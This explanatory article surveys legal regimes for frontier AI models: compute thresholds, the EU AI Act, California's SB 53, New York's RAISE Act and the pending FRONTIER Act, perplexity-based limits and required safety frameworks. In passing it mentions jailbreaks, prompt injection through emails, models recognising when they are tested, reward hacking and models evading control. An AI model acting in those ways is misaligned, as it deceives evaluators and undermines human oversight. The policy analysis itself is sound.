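# Legal governance of frontier general-purpose AI models

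## What frontier models are and why governments consider special laws for them

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can perform many different tasks, such as summarising a contract, writing software and answering a question about chemistry. Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have the money and computing power to train them. These companies are known as frontier developers. The European Union and several American states have passed laws specifically for these models, and a federal bill is pending in the US Congress. Most of these laws require developers to document how they manage severe risks, publish at least part of that documentation, and report serious incidents. Much else is undecided, including who should check the developers'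 work, who may stop a dangerous model and who pays if one does great harm.

A model is at the frontier only by comparison with others, so it can lose that status without changing. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score of AI capability, the best model scored 5 in early 2023 and 53.4 on the version of the index adopted in September 2026. The record changed hands 28 times in that period, according to Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory*. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) points out that a legal threshold fixed today will in time cover many ordinary models, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply. Statutes still need a threshold that courts can apply, and most American ones base it on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to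 train a model.

Some definitions of frontier models include danger as well as capability. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define them as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The word "could" matters because a regulator who waits for proof that a model can help build a weapon will be too late to regulate its training or release. They exclude narrow systems, such as one that only designs toxic molecules, because the developer can foresee the harm and more targeted laws can address it. They also acknowledge that their definition is too loose for a statute.

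### How developers train, release and use a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. The model weights are the numbers that record those strengths. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report is a survey by over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

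The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the network further on selected material, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from this stage and from letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer. A model can therefore become much more capable without new pre-training.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, so what a law can later achieve depends largely on how the developer handles the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers and sells access through a website or programming interface can monitor for misuse, block requests and withdraw the model. A developer may instead publish the weights for anyone to download. This greatly helps researchers and poorer companies, but users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

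A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. Outsiders know especially little about this use, and a law that applies only when a model is released won't cover it. The pending federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts a model as deployed only once a third party can use it, so its drafters had to name internal use separately to cover it.

### Benefits and risks

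In some studies, programmers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20 to 30 percent faster. AI systems have diagnosed patients more accurately than physicians in certain simulated cases, and scientists use them to review literature and analyse data. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, counted at least 700 million weekly users of AI systems by then. Often the same skills can be used to help or to harm. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and owners can fix such flaws if they find them before attackers do.

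They sort the risks into three classes. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society, such as lost jobs and weaker critical thinking among people who rely on it. The EU AI Act instead uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever the cause.

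The evidence is stronger for some risks than for others. Fraud and cyberattacks using AI are well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common the fraud is. Concern about loss of control rests far more on laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for it, but that judgment is a year old, and they saw that the relevant abilities were already improving.

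American frontier laws cover only a small part of these risks, which they call catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act's definition is typical. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition excludes unemployment and weakened judgment. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

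### The 2023 case for regulating the frontier

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it meant to regulate uses of AI, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants but not for spam filters. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Risto Uuk (2026) recounts how this approach left a gap for general-purpose models, since one model can underlie thousands of applications. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, had pointed out the gap in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators filled it during the negotiations.

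Anderljung and 23 colleagues gave the fuller argument for regulating the model itself. The group included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not every member endorsed every claim.

They began from the observation that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error tends to fall smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Farsi, have improved abruptly. Other researchers doubt that these improvements are really abrupt. Even if they are right, capabilities can still appear unexpectedly, because nobody can test a model on every task and models gain abilities after release, as users find better prompts, train them on new data or connect them to tools. For example, telling a model to think step by step made it better at solving problems.

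Events since then mostly support them. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. More models could also distinguish a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a limited set of vetted organisations because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aftermath. The White House, which had until then opposed such rules, briefly explored government review of models before release, and in June settled for a voluntary scheme. Mythos is an imperfect example, because Anthropic found out what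 the model could do before the public had access to it, though the government had no procedure in place.

Even a developer that knows what its model can do must still stop users from doing harm with it, and Anderljung and colleagues regarded reliable control of powerful models as a largely unsolved technical problem. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it hands over its owner's data. Whether an output is harmful also often depends on context that the developer cannot see. For example, persuasive text that serves as an internal memo at one company may be disinformation when a propagandist uses it.

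Safeguards have improved since 2023, but Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations. A legal duty to have safeguards therefore achieves little unless somebody judges how well they work. A closed model can still be withdrawn, though only crudely. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and that within hours the company had disabled both for every customer.

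Nobody can do that once the weights are on other people's computers. The last part of the 2023 argument is that capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time and running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could make one. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them publicly. Researchers at Stanford then used the outputs of an OpenAI model to train an imitation of ChatGPT for under $600, although later work found that models trained this way fell short of the original. Thieves can also spread a model by stealing its weights, even before a release.

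The difference in cost between developing a model and copying one has since grown. Developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has become cheap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model on the outputs of its R1 model for about $10,000. Distillation cannot advance the frontier because it needs an existing model, but it shortens the frontier developers' lead. Ball estimated in 2025 that a capability available only at high cost would be about ten times cheaper within a year.

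The frontier is the right place to look for new dangers because everyone else will soon have the same capabilities. For the same reason, a law confined to frontier developers mostly gives governments extra time, which they need to use before those capabilities spread.

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. A developer bears the cost of caution, while much of the cost of an accident falls on other people. Government, they argued, needs three things:

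- standards for safe development and release, which experts, companies and civil society would write together and revise often;
- visibility into what developers are doing, through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers;
- means of compliance, from voluntary certification through fines to a licence for releasing or even developing a model.

They reserved licences for activities where the evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and milder methods looked inadequate. Even control during development has precedents. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before testing, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection.

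Self-regulation has been better than nothing, but its results are limited. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are written rules for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from their models. By mid-2026, five developers had agreed to let a federal office test models before release. But CSIS cites some poor ratings. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, and SaferAI gave the best company 34 percent for the maturity of its risk management. The institute lobbies for regulation, so its ratings deserve some caution. Anthropic's Mythos model shows the limits of self-regulation more clearly. Anthropic held it back as a voluntary pledge required, but no authority could have compelled Anthropic, or a less careful competitor, to do so.

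### The case against special laws

Fraud, hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, whatever tool the criminal uses, and people harmed by a careless company can sue it. One argument against a separate regime for models is therefore that it would be unnecessary and would burden developers for what their customers do. Ball, who distrusts central regulators, takes this argument seriously but still thinks that policing how models are used will not suffice. Some precautions are mainly in the developer's hands, such as checking training data for security flaws, making a model resist jailbreaks and watching for illicit requests. Criminals and hostile governments are also much harder for the law to reach than a handful of large companies. Existing law addresses many harms, but it is least effective where the harm is largest and the culprit is out of reach.

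Early rules may also lock in the wrong practices. Many compute thresholds were set before there were models that reason step by step, and Ball notes that they would have missed some of those models even though they were plainly at the frontier. New York's legislators added distilled models to a draft of their law, probably because of DeepSeek, and then removed them. Anderljung and colleagues themselves worried about locking in the wrong practices, and also that rules could hamper safety research, entrench the biggest companies or come under those companies' influence. Bengio and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

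The usual answer is to keep the detail out of the statute. Uuk points to the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance and that officials can revise without amending the law. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act because it would license independent bodies to judge developers' safety frameworks instead of writing technical standards into law. Both designs are sensible but have little track record, since the European Commission has had power to enforce its rules only since 2 August 2026 and the FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

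Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a deeper objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects is set by people and organisations, which change slowly, and not by capability. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them. If they are right, a law based on the capabilities of a few companies targets the wrong variable. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they would centre policy on resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm), which they consider the most neglected defence today.

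They are also wary of forecasts that AI will automate AI research and cause explosive progress. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. Forecasts of social effects have an even weaker record. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted the technology of the following years very accurately but got its social impacts mostly wrong. A legislature that regulates based on predicted harms is relying on the less reliable kind of prediction.

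The argument is more persuasive about benefits and jobs, where institutions do slow change, than about attacks. A hospital needs years of trials before it adopts a new drug, but a criminal with a list of unpatched flaws can exploit them without anyone's permission. The two camps also overlap in practice. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that synthesise DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is a resilience measure. Bommasani co-wrote the report on frontier policy that California's governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, an earlier and much stricter bill. The camps disagree about how much of a government's limited attention a few developers should get.

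### The main laws

Four enacted laws and one pending bill carry most of the argument at present.

- The EU AI Act, enacted in 2024, places documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and adds risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.
- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks, requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers.
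- New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, ended up close to SB 53 after amendment, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315, approved in 2026, goes further than either by requiring evaluation by a third party.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that went to House committees on 23 July 2026 according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), would create national duties, licensed verifiers and emergency orders, and would displace state rules on the same subjects, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out.

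## Which models and developers a law covers

A company needs to know, preferably before it starts training a model, whether a frontier law will apply to it. Legislators have used four kinds of trigger to settle this:

- training compute, where the law applies once training has taken more than a set number of operations;
- money, where it applies once a company's revenue or its spending on AI passes a set sum;
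- measured capability, where it applies to models that do well enough on tests;
- official designation, where it applies once an authority names the model.

Most laws combine two or more of these, but compute does most of the work on both sides of the Atlantic.

### The compute lines

The EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model exceeding this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model nevertheless poses no systemic risk.

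The American threshold is ten times higher. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose model) trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. The pending FRONTIER Act would use the same threshold.

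Compute gives courts a clear number, and developers can estimate it in advance because they reserve chips and electricity long before a large training run. American legislators can therefore impose duties on a company that has only begun to train a model.

A rough estimate needs only two figures, the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens (the fragments of words in the training text):

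training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much again, and 2 + 4 = 6. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

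This amount of compute is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The developer would have to notify the European Commission, but the model would not count as a frontier model under California law. With the same number of parameters, it would take about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the calculation should include only the active parameters.

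### How later training counts

The formula covers only pre-training, but the legal definitions also include later training. In the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the total includes fine-tuning (further training on selected material), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other substantial modifications. A model can therefore become a frontier model in law well after its pre-training has ended. If the developer in the example used 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would rise to 5.6 × 10^25, still below the American threshold. To reach the threshold, the developer would have to use 6.4 × 10^25 operations after pre-training, almost 1.8 times the original run.

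Some computing is harder to classify. The EU Act's recitals count the generation of synthetic training data towards the total. The American bill leaves open whether this counts, and whether a distilled model's total includes the compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from. If it does not, a developer could train a very large model, keep it for internal use and sell a distilled version that falls below the threshold. The public would then be using a model that is not classed as a frontier model, although the larger one still would be.

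The bill is also unclear about companies that build on another developer's model. Suppose one developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25. On a literal reading, the result is a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the second company may be a frontier developer even though it did less than a fifth of the training. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Here that would be 3 × 10^25 operations, so the second company would not count as the model's provider.

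### Designation in the European Union

The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can also designate a model that falls below 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, the quality of its training data, its benchmark results and its reach. The Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

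The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it is unclear whether the Commission has yet used its power to designate a model. It has had little need to, because the compute presumption already covers the leading models. The power would matter more if developers learned to build such models with under 10^25 operations. The Commission could then add a model without new legislation, but it would first have to notice the model and gather enough evidence to withstand a court challenge. The FRONTIER Act contains no equivalent power.

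### Revenue and spending

A compute threshold alone would put a university consortium under the same rules as Google, so American legislators add tests of company size. The FRONTIER Act would create three tiers, and each higher tier would also carry the duties of those below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new frontier model; incident reports |
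| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration; reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

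Both sums include the company's affiliates, cover the preceding 36 months and are recalculated on the first day of each month. Spending means money used to develop, train, modify, secure or evaluate AI, so spending on safety testing also moves a company towards the next tier.

Under the federal bill, a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A laboratory that spends $3 billion on research and sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, however capable its models. The middle tier's revenue test is easy to pass, at $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, so spending decides most cases. California uses only revenue, and defines large developers as those that took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that has revenue of $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI in three years would be large under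 the federal bill but not in California.

A company's revenue is a fair guide to whether it can afford an auditor, but a poorer guide to how dangerous its models are, because the danger depends on what the models can do rather than on what the company sells.

### Frontier models below the American line

In December 2026 Anthropic published information that weakens the case for using training compute to decide which models a law covers. It accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an article by Jared Kaplan, the company's co-founder and chief science officer. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders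 generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under American law, unless Anthropic counts compute differently from how the statutes do. How much this matters depends on whether a duty applies to the model or to the developer.

A developer with ample revenue and spending might train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later a better one with 6 × 10^25. It would remain a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act because the first model is a frontier model, so it would have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. But the framework has to cover only frontier models, so it could leave out the second model. The developer could also release that model without a public risk report. It would not have to report theft of the model's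 weights as a critical safety incident, because the bill defines such incidents by reference to frontier models. The Secretary of Commerce could not use an emergency order to restrict the model. If the developer had never trained the first model, it would have no obligations under the Act.

Duties tied to the developer therefore hold up better than duties tied to the model, but they lose this advantage in practice if the bill applies them only to models above the threshold. Legislators could fix this by using compute or money to identify the developer and applying the duties to all of its most capable models.

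The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation but could not lower them. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary aim for thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. As algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous model needs less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, close to the EU threshold.

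The power to raise thresholds addresses Ball's worry that a fixed threshold will eventually cover ordinary companies. But while cheaper chips bring harmless models above the threshold, better algorithms let dangerous ones stay below it. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years but could not lower them if they proved too high; Congress would have to do that. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53, though the legislature has to make the change.

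### The proposal to lower the line to 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish argues that the higher threshold has already failed, because an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, fell outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

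By October 2026, a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, was circulating in Congress. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. In late November he added that the costs would fall on smaller developers and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

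That comparison looks weaker after Anthropic's disclosure a few days later. If some models that advanced the frontier took under 10^26 operations, they were within a factor of ten of the proposed line. Sacks's point about startups is a strong objection to a line based on compute alone, because training at 10^25 operations will keep getting cheaper. The objection is much weaker if the law also requires the developer to be large, as Anthropic recommends, because the size test then protects startups and the compute line can be low enough to cover efficient models.

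### Regulating companies instead of models

A law could instead drop the compute threshold, select companies by their spending on AI, and apply duties to everything they develop, including experimental models and models for internal use. Its coverage would then not shrink as efficiency improves. Many safeguards already operate at the company level, such as server security, procedures for stopping a release, and the treatment of employees who raise concerns. A company also knows its spending from its ordinary accounts, whereas the compute used for a model is usually a trade secret.

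A threshold based only on spending would cover some of the wrong companies. A bank might spend $1 billion on fraud-detection software without building anything close to a frontier model, so the law would still need a test of what the company builds. It would also need to say which models need a full risk assessment, or developers would have to write one for every minor experiment. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that cheaply turns an open model into a dangerous one. Compute thresholds miss that company too, and any law aimed at a few developers may fail to cover it.

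California has not settled on which AI companies to cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists this choice among the decisions that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Recommendations that California published eight days later call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), gives no compute threshold for these standards. The recommendations are not law. If the legislature adopts them, it will have to decide how much of the regime a ten-person startup can bear, which is what thresholds are used to settle.

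### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do come closest to measuring what worries legislators. They would catch efficient models, distilled models and models improved through reinforcement learning, regardless of compute. McCandlish wants policy to consider a model's actual capabilities and how fast AI is speeding up research, alongside the size of a training run. The federal government already uses a classified capability threshold in its voluntary scheme under the June 2026 executive order.

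The main difficulty with capability tests is timing. A developer gets results only once it has a model to test, and by then thieves may have had months to try to steal the weights. The tests also need updating, because a fixed pass mark would soon cover hundreds of models. A relative mark, such as a score close to the best model's, would adjust automatically, but a company's legal position would then depend on its competitors' latest releases. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and a developer that wants to avoid being covered by the law has little reason to draw out its model's best performance.

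For these reasons, tests work better as the second stage of deciding whom a law covers than as the first. A law can use compute or spending to determine which developers have to run the tests, then use the results to determine what else they must do.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another measure, perplexity, as a basis for limits that developers would agree among themselves. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At each point in a test text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the *loss* is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing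 among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. Pachocki points out that small drops in loss came with large, unforeseen new abilities, most recently in mathematics and cybersecurity. Ordinary benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, but he expects progress in pre-training to remain informative.

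One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls when a developer finds a way to pre-train a better model with the same number of operations. An employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, preferred perplexity for this reason in a personal comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to it as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, which can make a model far more capable without changing its pre-training loss. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of what finished models can do. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

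| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have nearly identical losses, but o3's capability score is 22 points higher than GPT-4o's. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, the most capable of the four. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

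Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond. A limit on loss would give them a reason to manipulate it, which he thinks is easy to do. They would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with larger pre-training behaved somewhat better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit on pre-training might therefore restrict the better-behaved models, though Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested complicates this result.

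The first objection is the most damaging, and Pachocki largely concedes it. According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, one weakness he lists is that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves a model without reducing its perplexity. He also admits that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, so progress near that floor would look slower than it was.

A statute would also have to account for developers measuring loss on different texts, a complaint Microsoft's AI chief made, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. Measuring loss per byte would correct for the different tokens but not the different texts. A regulator would need its own test text, kept secret so that developers could not train on it, and access to each model from before reinforcement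 learning.

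## Written safety frameworks and published risk assessments

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large developers to write a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. The EU's AI Act imposes similar duties in broad terms, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out the details for companies that choose to sign it.

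Of the three state laws, only California's is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's takes effect the same day but does not require large developers to have a framework until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York and Illinois copied most of California's wording, so the three laws differ mainly in details.

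### Writing the framework and setting thresholds

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a company that rarely hires outside assessors could arguably comply by disclosing that. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter, requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics.

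The EU Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. METR (2025) quotes a definition of that phrase as going "beyond best practice", so on paper a company cannot comply just by copying its competitors. METR has also published a template that combines California's requirements with the Code's. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. The signatory then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

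The most important part of a framework is its thresholds, the levels of capability at which the developer must take further action. Under the state laws, the developer chooses both the thresholds and the response. Each signatory to the Code must define measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one that its current model has not reached. A company therefore has to decide what it would do about a more dangerous model before it has one to sell. It must also estimate when it will reach the next tier.

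The Code also requires a safety margin. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once its model enables 30 percent of novices to complete a laboratory procedure used in making a pathogen. In its trial, 27 percent succeed. Under the state laws, the developer can treat the model as below the threshold unless its own framework allows for error. A signatory to the Code must consider that its testers may not have found everything the model can do, that the model may improve after the test, and that users may get round the safeguards. With a margin of five percentage points, the model would count as having reached the threshold. The developer chooses the size of the margin, which need only be "appropriate".

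### Testing the model and applying safeguards

None of the state laws prescribes a test for dangerous capabilities. The developer must describe how it assesses them and later summarise the results, so a weak test, properly described, would meet both requirements.

The Code sets out a procedure. During training, the developer runs lighter tests, often automated ones, at trigger points it has chosen in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute. Before release it must complete a full assessment:

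1. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios for how each could lead to harm.
2. It tests the model, including open-ended testing for abilities nobody expected, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

The estimate in the second step goes beyond what most companies do. They typically only compare test results with capability thresholds, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Risk depends on more than capability. For example, a model that can help design a pathogen poses less risk if only a few vetted laboratories can use it than if anyone can download it. However, the Code accepts a purely qualitative estimate such as "moderate", so a signatory can meet this requirement with very little analysis.

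The state laws again require developers to describe their safeguards. The Code requires safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by further training. It suggests, but does not require, methods such as filtering the training data, monitoring requests and opening access in stages. The developer must also specify which kinds of attacker, including its own staff, its security measures are meant to keep out. It need not protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

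### Deciding on internal use and release

The American and European rules differ most here. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". The statute does not define "extensively" and sets no level of risk at which the developer must hold back. If the framework sets no such level either, SB 53 does not prohibit the developer from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous.

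A developer that has signed the Code may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until they are, though it writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk itself. The duty also covers internal use, but the full assessment is required only before the model goes on the market. Until then the developer may rely on the lighter tests, unless their results show that more assessment is needed.

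The states handle internal use through confidential reports. In California, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if the state agrees. All three laws exempt these summaries from public records requests.

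### Reporting on the model and revising the framework

Any frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small developer's report needs little more than contact details, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can publish this in a system card, a technical document that many developers already release with a new model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a requirement that the summaries be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare companies.

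Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must give the reason and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though all three laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The Code's Model Report goes to the AI Office and contains much more. The developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that justification. It must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results. It must also outline how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. Only national security law can justify redactions. The developer publishes only a summary, and only where necessary. European officials therefore learn far more than Californian ones, but the public may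 learn about as much in either place.

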